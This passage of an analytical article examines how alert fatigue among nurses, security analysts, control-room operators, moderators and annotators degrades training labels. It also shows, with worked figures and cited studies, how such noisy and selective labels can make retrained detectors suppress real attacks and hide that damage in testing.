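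The top of the range fits the video recordings by Bonafide's group, in which 87% to more than 99% of alarms were non-actionable, depending on the unit and the study. These measurements support the claim for non-actionable alarms, but not for false ones. They all come from units that treat children, so they are weak evidence about adult wards.

An engineer who trains a model on such alarms has to choose between these definitions. In Lawless's count, the base rate is 5% if the label means "led to a change in treatment" and 32% if it means "not false".

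The number of alarms is just as hard to establish. In *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies and reported 150 to 400 alarms a day, most of them false. That figure comes from one of the studies, and it is unclear from the review whether it applies to a patient, a nurse or a whole unit, which makes a large difference. A 12-day count at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, cited by Fernandes and colleagues, averaged 350 alarms per bed per day, and 771 in one intensive care unit.

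A nurse can sometimes settle an alarm at a glance, such as when a sensor has slipped off. Otherwise, she may have to measure the patient's vital signs herself. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) cites an estimate that each set takes about five minutes to measure and record. Doing this for 350 alarms a day at one bed would take 29 hours of nursing. Even a nurse with a single patient could not check every alarm this way, so nurses have to decide which ones to check.

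Staff can tell within minutes whether a sensor is loose, but a patient's decline may take hours or days to become clear, and treatment may prevent it. A consultant often rereads a scan that a resident read overnight, whereas staff seldom review a silenced alarm unless the patient comes to harm. Nurses respond to alarms while caring for patients, so any label is a by-product of that work. A log that records only when the sound stopped doesn't show whether the nurse examined the patient or just pressed the button.

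Most research on alarm fatigue can't fill this gap because it relies on what staff say about themselves. Michels and colleagues counted 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue in the publications they reviewed. Sixteen were questionnaires and only six were observations or direct measurements, some of which measured the number of alarms rather than how staff responded. In one study that Bråberg and colleagues include, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. This suggests the behaviour is common, but silencing a false alarm isn't a labelling error, and the survey doesn't show how many of the silenced alarms were true.

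Self-reports can also miss bad labels. The doctors that Newton and colleagues interviewed dealt mainly with on-screen alerts about prescriptions and patient records. Some reported less fatigue from alerts they found useless. One felt none because the hospital's alerts weren't worth relying on, and a questionnaire might record that doctor as free of alert fatigue. But if the doctor dismisses the alerts unread, the database still stores each dismissal as though it were a judgement, so a low fatigue score can accompany labels that contain almost no information.

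The same interviews include other reasons for unreliable responses that have little to do with the number of alerts. One doctor said nobody had explained how to respond, so "you just choose something that makes sense". Another said an alert sent to a whole team became "everyone's job", so people gave it lower priority. Some junior doctors clicked through warnings when a colleague had told them to prescribe the drug, so the stored response reflected the colleague's decision. By contrast, a doctor who felt personally and legally responsible for discharge medicines was grateful for alerts about them. Labels from the same people in one hospital can therefore vary widely in quality, depending on who they think is responsible for the answer.

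These are accounts from 20 volunteers, and the researchers did not compare them with records of what the doctors did. The accounts suggest where to look for bad labels but can't show how many there are.

### Security operations centres

The most quoted false-alert rate in security comes from the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), and it is one analyst's estimate. The researchers recruited participants through senior managers rather than by random sampling, and their interviewees came from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was genuine, and another estimated 50 in 200, a 25-fold difference.

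Part of the disagreement is about what "false alarm" means. Several interviewees distinguished false alarms from benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate cause. Benign triggers also make up much of Yang's data. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers, so the figure doesn't mean the detector was wrong 99% of the time. Other alerts came from crude rules. One customer sold an item called a "drop table", apparently a piece of folding furniture, and every sale set off an alarm because the same words appear in a common attack on databases. The analysts could not switch the rule off without losing its protection against real attacks.

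Yang and colleagues replaced such estimates with a count. Their figure of 0.01% represents 1,114 alerts linked to successful attacks out of about 14.4 million. It covers only the last 578 days of their data, from December 2020 to July 2022, rather than all 115 million alerts. Ndichu and colleagues describe the result as a share of daily alerts, which suggests about two a day, but a single break-in on 10 November 2021 produced 1,101 of the 1,114 within a few hours. The other 13 fell on at most 13 days, so at least 564 of the 578 days had no alerts linked to a successful attack.

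Without that break-in, the rate would be about one alert in 1.1 million. A rate based on alerts is therefore a poor measure of how often an analyst meets a new attack. It also leaves out attacks that nobody found. The researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, and they say some of these might belong to attacks the centre missed.

The November break-in also shows how long it can take to find out what happened. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., after the intruder had entered a database server. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 a.m., but the team did not restore a copy of the server for forensic analysis until 23 December. Over 20 years, the centre discovered about two thirds of attacks on the day they began. Discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks started outside working hours than during them. Fewer people worked at night, which could explain the delay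 even if staff were just as alert.

An engineer who doubts an older label may also no longer have the evidence needed to check it. To reduce the number of alerts, the monitoring software combined scans of many machines into one alert and left out the list of targets. The team could recover the targets from connection logs, but it could keep those logs for only two years.

Automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day for the centre's nine staff. Even if all nine had spent eight hours every day only on alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one. Regardless of what the database recorded, most of those alerts can't have received a separate, considered decision.

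A careful answer takes much longer because the analyst has to gather evidence from several places. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, say a thorough investigation should first establish whether the alert is relevant to the customer, then look for related alerts, examine how the affected machine normally behaves, and finally look for evidence that the attack succeeded. Their earlier evaluation found that following this order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%. An analyst who was right 80% of the time would improve to about 91%.

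The team then watched five junior analysts at a commercial centre investigate real alerts. Successful attacks were so rare that the researchers had to replay ten through the centre's sensors. Two analysts judged each of the 200 alerts, 22 of which came from attacks. The analysts often relied on assumptions instead of considering all the relevant evidence. However, they were interns with about three months' experience, and they were thinking aloud while researchers listened. The 11% share of attack alerts was also far higher than in Yang and colleagues' data, so the analysts may have been more suspicious than on an ordinary day.

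Direct measurements of analysts' accuracy are scarce. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study, of four people, that had really tested whether working analysts could explain their decisions. In their own study, they gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on real alarms from that centre. The analysts made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause.

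With 72 answers, that is about 60 correct decisions and 28 correct explanations, so more than half of the correct decisions came with a wrong or imprecise reason. Written reasons may therefore be less reliable than the labels an engineer hopes to check with them. The 83% is also less impressive than it looks, because an analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored at least 67%. At least four of the six cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled security scan or an unstable wireless connection.

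The exercise did not compare analysts early and late in a shift, so it did not measure whether their accuracy declines. Ndichu and colleagues cite interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues as evidence of a decline, but those interviews recorded perceptions rather than measured accuracy, so an engineer can't use them to estimate the error rate of labels from the sixth hour of a shift.

The interviews are better evidence about the pressures on analysts. Centres that monitor other companies' networks risk looking incompetent, or even paying a fine, if they fail to report an attack. One engineer said that most analysts were "afraid not to raise" alarms with the customer. This fear should produce unnecessary escalations. Some centres, however, judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards dismissing alerts quickly. Two centres using the same detector could therefore collect labels with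 opposite biases.

Analysts at an outside provider may also lack information that an in-house team can get by asking. One manager described an in-house analyst turning round to consult a colleague three feet away. An analyst working for a government customer might never see the network diagrams because they are classified. Even an in-house team can miss local facts. In Yang and colleagues' data, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

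Senior analysts or customers usually check alerts that a junior analyst escalates, but the check can fail. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A team in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. If the second team's decision had overwritten the first team's in a database, a wrong label would have replaced a correct one.

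### Industrial control rooms

In a refinery or power station, an alarm sounds when a measurement such as pressure or tank level passes a set limit. On older control panels, every alarm needed its own light and wiring, so engineers often had to remove one to make room for another. After computers made new alarms almost free, installers began routinely setting alarms at 20% and 80% of each instrument's range, whether or not an operator needed to act at those points.

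Such an alarm can be accurate and still useless, so the share of "true" alarms is a poor measure of a control room. Engineers usually count alarms per operator instead. Under the British guideline EEMUA 191, a long-run average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in normal operation, and up to about ten in the first ten minutes after a serious disturbance is manageable.

Alarm rates in real emergencies can be far higher. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is 25 a minute, or about 25 times the guideline's limit for a disturbance. This count comes from one accident and doesn't represent a typical day.

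One fault can set off dozens of alarms as its effects spread through a plant, so true alarms tend to arrive together. An operator has much less time to think about each alarm during such a flood than when one arrives alone. Operators may therefore respond least carefully to the most serious events. Averaging an operator's accuracy over a month would hide this, because quiet periods make up most of the month.

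Control room operators find out sooner than security centre analysts whether an alarm was real. If a tank is overfilling, its level keeps rising, and the instruments record this within minutes. But if the operator closes a valve in time, the record shows the level returning to normal, much as it would after a harmless fluctuation. To tell the two apart, engineers need to know the operator's actions as well as the outcome.

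The operator's job is to keep the plant running, so labels are a by-product here too. Pressing "acknowledge" typically silences the horn and records that someone has noticed the alarm, not whether it was justified. Training a model to treat acknowledged alarms as false when no further action followed would add a judgement that the operator never made. Investigators may reconstruct each decision after an accident, but ordinary shifts rarely get such scrutiny.

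### Content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and each decision can be used directly as a label. The record is therefore clearer evidence of the reviewer's judgement than an acknowledged alarm is. The share of flagged posts that actually break the rules depends on how they were flagged. Software that flags only near-copies of banned images will send moderators mostly real violations, whereas users may report any post they dislike.

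In content moderation, no later event settles whether a post was hateful, in the way that a burst tank or a confirmed theft can settle whether an alert was correct. Moderators apply the platform's written policy, which two careful people can read differently. If the policy changes, a label that was correct last year may be wrong for the next model even though the moderator made no mistake.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company's review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. The figure is old and self-reported, but it suggests that people who label full-time under detailed rules can still make many mistakes.

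Quotas affect how carefully a moderator can review each post. A moderator who has to review 800 posts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 36 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. A plainly harmless photograph might take her five seconds, but watching all of a two-minute video takes up the time for more than three posts. She will probably make most of her errors on long or ambiguous posts, even at the start of her shift.

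Audits can create a different problem. Suppose an auditor rechecks 50 of a labeller's decisions each week and requires 95% to be right. The labeller passes with two mistakes and fails with three. If her true accuracy is exactly 95%, she will fail in about 46% of weeks by chance. This gives her a reason to guess what the auditor would say, which raises their agreement without necessarily bringing her labels closer to the policy's meaning.

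Moderation has better ways to correct wrong approvals than many alert queues, because a harmful post that a moderator leaves up stays visible and other users can report it again. No similar group of users sees a wrongly dismissed security alert. This safeguard is weaker in a private group whose members all approve of the post. Moderation also allows people to appeal when their posts are removed.

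### Contracted annotation

A contracted annotator labels data for a client and usually has no other responsibility for the case. The client chooses the sample and can make half of it positive even if true cases are very rare in practice. That gives annotators more practice with true cases than a security analyst gets. But the correct label rarely becomes known without a check, so the client has to compare several annotators, ask an expert, or include items with known answers.

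Whether annotators are paid by the item or by the hour determines who pays for careful work. An annotator who earns five cents an item and spends 12 seconds on each makes $15 an hour. If she spends 24 seconds, she makes $7.50. With an hourly wage, the client pays for the extra time. But incentives hardly changed accuracy in the experiments by Beck's and Hata's teams, although a strict, visible threshold made many of Hata's workers stop. Payment rules may therefore affect who keeps working more than how carefully each person works.

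The time a label takes varies widely with the task. The students who labelled Setswana tweets eventually spent less than nine seconds on each. Two members of Yang and colleagues' research team, rather than contractors, spent one to two months annotating 227 reports on past attacks, extracting details from roughly six to 11 reports per working day. Even at that pace, they could establish when an attack began in only 54% of cases, because many reports did not include this information.

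Sending a security centre's alerts to contractors would therefore solve only part of its problem. The contractors would have no other duties and could spend more time on each alert, but they would not know that a colleague had set up a test scanner or that a customer sells folding tables. Clients can include such facts in written instructions only if somebody has recorded them.

### The five settings compared

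| Setting | How often alerts are true | When the truth emerges | Cost of a careful answer | Who checks it | Job or by-product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital wards | 5% or 32% in Lawless's count, depending on the definition; about 1% actionable on Bonafide's ward | Minutes for a loose sensor, hours or days for a patient's decline | A glance, or about five minutes for a set of vital signs | Often nobody, unless harm follows | By-product |
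| Security centres | 0.01% linked to successful attacks (Yang and colleagues); 1% to 25% in analysts' estimates (Alahmadi and colleagues) | Often the same day for discovered attacks, with weeks of investigation; never for the rest | Searches across several sources | Senior analysts or customers, mainly for escalated alerts | By-product |
| Control rooms | Depends on where engineers set the limits | Usually minutes | Checking other instruments, with little time during a flood | Investigators, after an accident | By-product |
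| Content moderation | Depends on how posts reach the queue | No later event settles it | Seconds to minutes, within any quota | Auditors, and users who appeal or report again | The job |
| Contracted annotation | The client chooses the mix | When an expert or known answer supplies it | Seconds to hours, at the annotator's or client's expense | Other annotators, experts or known-answer items | The job |

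### Why agreement rates can't rank the settings

Differences in published accuracy figures mostly reflect differences between the tests, so they are a poor guide to which workers label most reliably. Anonymous crowd workers who checked image descriptions for Hata's team averaged 93% to 95%, Facebook's moderators were right in fewer than 90% of cases, and Moosmann and colleagues' full-time security analysts scored 83%. Hata's team had deliberately made its known-answer items easy, whereas the security cases were designed to vary in difficulty.

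Agreement between reviewers is no easier to compare, because it depends on the base rate. Suppose two reviewers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and make their mistakes independently. Give them one queue in which half the cases are true and another in which 1% are:

| | 50% of cases true | 1% of cases true |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 95% |
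| Raw agreement | 79% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.10 |

The reviewers are equally good in both queues, but when true cases are rare, their raw agreement is higher because they agree on so many easy dismissals. Their kappa is much lower because it treats most of those agreements as chance. Someone comparing a balanced annotation project with a security queue could therefore conclude that either group of reviewers is more reliable, depending on the measure.

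The criteria for a correct label also vary, even within one profession. At the centre that Kersten and colleagues studied, analysts dismiss failed attacks on internet-facing machines. Yang and colleagues put failed attacks in a separate category, which made up 27% of their alerts. Analysts at two centres could each follow their own rules and still label more than a quarter of the same alerts differently. Two hospital nurses might agree that an alarm was unimportant but disagree about whether it was false.

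High agreement may also come from working arrangements. An in-house analyst who asks the manager beside her will tend to give the manager's answer, and a moderator may learn to predict her auditor's decisions. These pairs are less independent than two annotators who never meet, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

Separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, measured against answers that don't depend on the reviewers, would be more informative. They would still depend on the difficulty of the test cases, and no set of cases suits a nurse and a security analyst equally well. Comparisons within one workplace are easier to defend. A hospital could compare responses to the same type of alarm on quiet and busy days, and a security centre could replay the same attacks early and late in a shift.

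## What unreliable labels do to the retrained model

A security centre that has measured its reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can calculate what a model will learn from their labels, as long as their mistakes depend only on whether an alert is true. Fatigue can make their mistakes depend on other factors too, and the damage to the model then depends on which alerts the tired reviewers miss.

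### What a model learns from an imperfect reviewer

Call the reviewer's sensitivity s and her specificity c, and take a case that is truly positive with probability p. She labels it positive if it is positive and she catches it, which has probability s × p. She also labels it positive if it is negative and she gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − c) × (1 − p). Adding the two and collecting the terms in p gives

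P(labelled positive) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

A model trained on enough of her labels will estimate this quantity instead of p. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which the error rates can differ from case to case.

Suppose her sensitivity is 90% and her specificity 95%, so the formula becomes 0.05 + 0.85p. It gives 6.7% for a login with a 2% chance of being an attack, and 56% for one with a 60% chance. Both figures are wrong, but the riskier login still ranks higher. The ranking stays correct whenever s + c exceeds 1, because the chance of a positive label then rises with p. If s + c equals 1, the labels contain no information. For example, someone who escalates a random 30% of all alerts has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, and the formula gives 30% for every case. If s + c is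 below 1, the ranking reverses.

If her sensitivity falls to 40% while her specificity stays the same, the two logins get 5.7% and 26%. The order is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 49 percentage points to 20, and a model needs more labels to detect a smaller gap. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a bound for the simplest case, where every label has the same chance η of being wrong. The number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2η)². The guarantee requires 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are wrong as when none are, and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong.

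Unreliable labels disrupt cut-offs more than rankings. The highest probability the model can learn is s, because even an event that is definitely an attack gets a positive label only when the reviewer catches it. If the sensitivity is 40%, a system that alerts only at a probability of 50% or more will never alert. An engineer who knew s and c could correct the cut-off by substituting 50% for p in the formula, which gives 22.5%. An engineer who didn't know them could still use the ranking, for example by sending analysts the 200 highest-scoring events each day.

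A cut-off of 50% doesn't need to change if false positives and false negatives are equally likely. Menon and colleagues show that this holds even if some cases are mislabelled more often than others, provided every case's error rate is below 50%. To adjust any other cut-off, the engineer would have to know the error rate of each case. With an error rate of 10%, for example, a cut-off of 3% has to become 12.4%. Alert queues typically need cut-offs far below 50%, because a missed attack does much more harm than a wasted investigation.

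These results assume that the model is flexible enough to match the label probabilities. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that even uniform random errors can reduce one common family of linear models to guessing. The measure engineers use to choose between models also matters. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) simulated 100 scoring functions of varying quality and compared their results on clean and noisy labels. The noise preserved their ranking by AUC (the chance that a function scores a random true case above a random false one) but did not reliably preserve their ranking by logistic loss, a standard training objective.

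### When errors follow a pattern

Unreliable labels can make the retrained model rank alert types in the wrong order. For example, alerts about logins from a new country might be true 5% of the time, and alerts about automatic forwarding of company email to an outside address 10% of the time. Forwarding alerts arrive by the dozen, and reviewers now catch only 40% of the true ones, compared with 90% for logins. If reviewers never escalate a false alert, the model learns a rate of 4.5% for logins and 4% for forwarding, so it wrongly ranks logins as more dangerous. This happens even though s + c is still above 1 for each type, because s differs between them.

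Uneven attention can reverse the retrained model's ranking of alert types when reviewers neglect alerts for reasons unrelated to how often they are true. For example, reviewers may ignore an alert because it repeats often, or because they still distrust a detector that has since been fixed. If they neglect alert types strictly in proportion to how rarely they are true, the ranking stays the same, but the low-ranked types fall further behind.

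Attacks that reviewers miss during busy hours can distort the model's ranking of alerts if its inputs reveal the time. Suppose login alerts are equally common by day and by night, and 5% are real attacks in both periods, but reviewers catch 90% of those attacks by day and 40% at night. A model with no information about time learns from labels that capture 65% of attacks overall, which leaves the ranking intact. If the hour is an input, the model learns that a night-time alert has a 2% chance of being an attack, compared with 4.5% by day. It will keep giving night-time attacks low scores even after the centre hires rested staff for the night shift. Removing the hour may not help, since other inputs can also reveal the time, such as an account that runs only nightly backups.

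The same thing can happen with individual reviewers. If one careless analyst handles every alert from a subsidiary, the model may learn that the subsidiary's computers are safe.

More data won't correct errors of this kind. Diochnos describes a standard model of noise in which each case has its own error rate, because people find some cases harder than others. The guarantees for that model hold only if every error rate is below one half. A reviewer who misses 60% of the true alerts of some type exceeds that limit, so most labels on those attacks are wrong.

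### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted training labels in two ways and compared the results. Their model reads a short message and picks an answer from a list, such as which department should handle a support ticket. In one run, they replaced some of the 2,818 training labels with wrong answers chosen at random. In another, they replaced each label they altered with the answer the clean model most often confused with it, so questions about logging in were labelled as questions about passwords. They tested every version on 1,065 items with unaltered labels.

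| Labels replaced | Replacement | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.9% | – |
| 10% | Random | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20% | Most easily confused answer | 79.4% | −7.4 |

At the same error rate, systematic errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. A simpler model that counts words and letter sequences showed a smaller difference at a 20% error rate, losing 10.1 points to systematic errors and 6.9 to random ones. At 40%, it lost 35.1 and 19.5 points, respectively.

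The noise also changed the model from overconfident to underconfident. The clean model's average confidence was 6.6 points higher than its accuracy. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, its confidence was 12.3 points lower than its accuracy, a change that would make any fixed cut-off unreliable. Part of that change may come from the final calibration step, in which Khan and Misri adjusted the probabilities using labels from the same corrupted file.

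Each noisy result comes from a single training run. A language model wrote all the messages and labels, so the experiment doesn't measure human errors. With systematic noise, the wrong labels all went to one plausible answer. Khan and Misri did not run a version that sent them all to an implausible answer, so the extra loss could be due to either the errors' concentration on one answer or that answer's plausibility.

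*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites work by Oyen and colleagues in which having 20% of the labels wrong reduced test accuracy by up to about 20% when the errors favoured a particular wrong class.

But systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models, which learn from human ratings to score the answers of other AI systems. Systematic shifts in the ratings barely changed performance on clean data, whereas random errors steadily reduced it, probably because moving every rating the same way leaves most of the ratings in the same order. An analyst who always demands more evidence may therefore do less harm than one who is strict only about forwarding alerts.

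Some models tolerate random label errors much better than others, so no single noise rate is safe for every detector. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) trained several models to identify the organism that a fragment of genetic code came from, then changed labels at random. One model's predictions hardly changed. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, remained stable until about 75% of the labels were wrong, while a neural network behaved erratically at much lower rates.

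### How an alert type disappears

Suppose 1,000 of the login alerts arrive each month. As before, 5% are true, so 50 report real password thefts, and nothing else in the data separates the true alerts from the false ones. The detector shows an alert type only if it estimates that at least 3% of alerts of that type are true. Engineers retrain the detector each month on that month's labels. Senior analysts have already corrected any wrong escalations, so every stored positive label is correct.

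| Month | Alerts shown | Real thefts | Thefts caught | Share labelled positive | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 4.5% | Still shown |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2.0% | Suppressed |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 0 | No labels | Still suppressed |

In the first month, reviewers catch 90% of the 50 thefts. In the second, they catch 40% and miss 30, and the estimated rate falls below the cut-off. So from the third month the centre misses all 50, including the 20 that even tired reviewers would have caught.

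With a cut-off of 3%, reviewers have to catch at least 60% of the thefts to keep these alerts visible. More generally, the model wrongly suppresses any group of alerts whose true rate lies between the cut-off and the cut-off divided by s, the reviewers' sensitivity. That range is 3% to 3.3% at a sensitivity of 90%, but widens to 3% to 7.5% at 40%. Alerts that are usually true will stay visible even with very poor labelling, so the main risk is that the loop will suppress types that are usually wrong but still worth checking.

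More evidence within an alert would limit the damage. If 100 of the 1,000 logins also involved an unfamiliar device, and 30 of those 100 were thefts, reviewers with a sensitivity of 40% would label 12% of the unfamiliar-device logins positive, and these logins would stay in the queue.

Correcting only the wrong escalations makes suppression more likely. If reviewers wrongly escalated 5% of the false alerts and nobody corrected them, the labelled rate in the second month would be 6.75%, and the login alerts would stay visible because the false escalations would offset the missed thefts. A centre that corrects only one kind of error should check how this affects its cut-offs.

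Older labels can delay the suppression. A model trained on both months together would estimate 3.25% and keep showing the alerts, but a third month at 40% would lower the estimate to 2.8%. REFINE, which drops older decision records, would lose this protection.

### Missing labels for suppressed alerts

Once the detector withholds the login alerts, engineers can handle them in several ways in the next training set. If they keep the old labels, the estimate stays at 2%. If they drop the old labels, the model has no login examples and scores logins by their resemblance to other alerts. If the database counts an alert that nobody acted on as false, each month adds 1,000 negative labels and the estimate falls towards zero. Under any of these policies, the true rate could rise from 5% to 20% and no label would show it. Only information from outside the queue, such as a customer's report or an audit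 of suppressed alerts, could reveal the change.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get labelled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to verification bias, a medical problem that Begg and Greenes described in 1983. If doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, a hospital can't properly measure its diagnostic accuracy from those patients alone.

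Retraining can make a model worse even when every label is correct, if people label only the cases the model shows them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example with two groups of cases. Every case is positive, but the model shows reviewers only the smaller group, which makes up 10% of the total, and they label it correctly. The model is so simple that it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. With labels for everyone, the best compromise is to score both groups equally. With labels for the visible group alone, a single round of retraining raises that group's score to the maximum and lowers the hidden group's to the minimum, which is as far as the model can get from the right answer.

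A more flexible model could have scored both groups highly, so the example proves only that the worst case can happen. Valdrighi and colleagues had lending in mind, where a bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. For alert queues, the example means that reviewers' errors and missing labels are separate sources of damage. Fatigue can push an alert type's score below the cut-off, and the missing labels then keep it there after the fatigue has passed.

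*PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system with a labelling gap. The system checks the quality of online content, and people label most of the items its model escalates. Many of the items the model passes automatically never get a label, and audits cover only some of them.

### When a shorter queue improves the labels

Suppression also shortens the queue, and reviewers with fewer false alerts to read may pay more attention to the rest. That would improve their labels and the next model, which would help counteract the damage.

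Whether the benefit outweighs the loss depends on which alerts the detector suppresses. Suppose the full queue holds 10,000 alerts a month, 250 of them true. Reviewers catch 20 of the 50 true login alerts and 120 (60%) of the other 200 true alerts. If the detector suppresses all login alerts, the queue shrinks by a tenth and reviewers lose those 20 catches. To catch more true alerts than before, they would have to raise their catch rate on the remaining 200 from 60% to over 70%. Reading the queue would also become slightly less rewarding, because the share of true alerts would fall from 2.5% to 2.2%.

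Suppose the detector instead suppresses 5,000 other alerts, of which only five are true. Reviewers were catching three of those five, so they would catch more true alerts than before if their catch rate on the rest rose by little more than one percentage point. The share of alerts that are true nearly doubles, to 4.9%. That increase should help if people had been ignoring alerts because they distrusted the detector or seldom saw a true one.

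In general, the number of true alerts that reviewers catch rises if

gain in sensitivity × true alerts still shown > catches lost through suppression

The formula counts all attacks equally, so a centre that fears one rare type more than the others would have to give it more weight. It also assumes that reviewers' duties stay the same. If managers respond to a shorter queue by cutting staff or connecting another noisy detector, alerts may get no extra attention to offset the attacks that are no longer caught.

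The order of events also matters. If the detector withholds the 5,000 mostly false alerts first, and reviewers' sensitivity to login alerts then recovers from 40% to 70%, the labelled rate rises to 3.5% and the login alerts remain visible. If the same recovery came a month after the login alerts were suppressed, they would stay suppressed, because reviewers would no longer see them to label them correctly. A loop can recover if attention returns before useful alert types fall below the cut-off, or if some suppressed alerts still reach a person. It gets worse if reviewers stay inattentive after the queue shrinks, or if the detector withholds the alert types they wrongly dismissed.

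There is little evidence that attention recovers. Recovery is plausible, but neither the study that removed doctors' non-critical alerts nor Roden and Layman's comparison of two queues measured the same people's accuracy as false alerts fell.

### How long exclusions last

Many security detectors use written rules instead of a trained model. If a rule raises too many false alerts, its maintainer can add an exclusion, which specifies a circumstance in which the rule should not raise an alert. For example, one rule raises an alert when a program opens the part of Windows memory that holds login credentials. Maintainers excluded several programs that do this for legitimate reasons.

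Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, tracked such exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They examined 8,234 changes to the logic of 2,355 rules over about nine years, and classified each change with a fixed test that compares the rule's exclusions before and after. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 were narrower at the end of the period and 37 were wider.

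Exclusions also lasted, with an estimated 86.7% still in force three years after they were introduced. The estimate accounts for exclusions that were less than three years old. When maintainers removed an exclusion, they usually did so within a year (76% of cases). They were no quicker to remove exclusions from a rule that was the collection's only defence against an attack technique, but that group had only 71 exclusions, too few to detect a modest difference.

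Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exclusion persists because it removes the alert that would have prompted someone to reconsider it. This explanation fits their data, but they didn't measure the effect. Many exclusions may have lasted because they were right, since a backup program that was harmless in 2021 is probably harmless now. The researchers looked only at the text of the rules, so they couldn't tell which exclusions were mistakes.

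It does show that some exclusions were risky. A program's author could meet the conditions for 64% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing a suitable filename, without special access to the computer. One rule detects programs that load a component used in making backup copies, as ransomware often does before it encrypts files. Its maintainer excluded everything in the Program Files folder and added a comment telling users to replace that exclusion with the specific applications they run. The broad exclusion has remained in the rule for three and a half years, and it applies for anyone who copies the rule unchanged.

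The test misclassifies some changes. Dhananjeyan checked a sample of 120 items by hand, confirmed 83% of the changes that the test had called new exclusions, and couldn't decide about 27 of the items. No one else labelled the sample. Correcting some known errors would raise the ratio above 5.4 to 1. For example, when a maintainer replaces two narrow exclusions with one broad one, the test counts the change as a withdrawal.

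Rule edits are good evidence of how people treat a suppression after making it. Each exclusion has a date and a visible effect, and maintainers could have revisited it, but they seldom did. Engineers who retrain a model have even less to revisit, because no line in the model records that it has stopped showing login alerts.

The 86.7% figure does not estimate how long a trained model will suppress an alert. A written exclusion stays until somebody deletes it, but a model has to relearn the suppression from the data at every retraining, and new labels on similar alerts might reverse it by accident. An exclusion also covers only the circumstance it names, while a model may extend a low score to anything similar. SigmaHQ's history contains no labels or measurements of analysts' accuracy. Commit messages, the short notes that maintainers attach to their changes, mention problems such as false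 positives or noise in 31% of the exclusions that could be matched to a single note, compared with 3% of most other revisions. False alerts evidently prompted many of the exclusions, but the history does not show whether the people who wrote them were fatigued.

### How the test set can hide the damage

Engineers normally test a retrained model before they deploy it. If the test labels come from the same reviewers as the training labels, the test may count the model's worst mistakes as correct answers.

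In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, reviewers labelled 140 of the 250 true alerts as positive, and 20 of those 140 were logins. If the new model withholds every login alert and shows all the other true ones, it catches 200 of the 250 attacks, a sensitivity of 80%. Measured against the reviewers' labels, it catches 120 of 140, or 86%. If the reviewers had missed every login theft, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, although the model would still catch only 80% of attacks. The measured sensitivity would also be 100% if the previous version had already suppressed the logins and the engineers drew their test cases only from alerts it had shown.

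A better model could fail the comparison. If it also showed the 1,000 login alerts, 980 would be counted against it as false, although 30 of those would be real thefts. An engineer trying to reduce false alerts would probably choose the model that does not show the login alerts.

Random errors in test labels usually lower a model's measured accuracy. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect model appears to be only 80% accurate, because it can't predict the errors. But if tired reviewers' errors follow the same pattern in the training and test labels, the model can learn to repeat them, which inflates its score.

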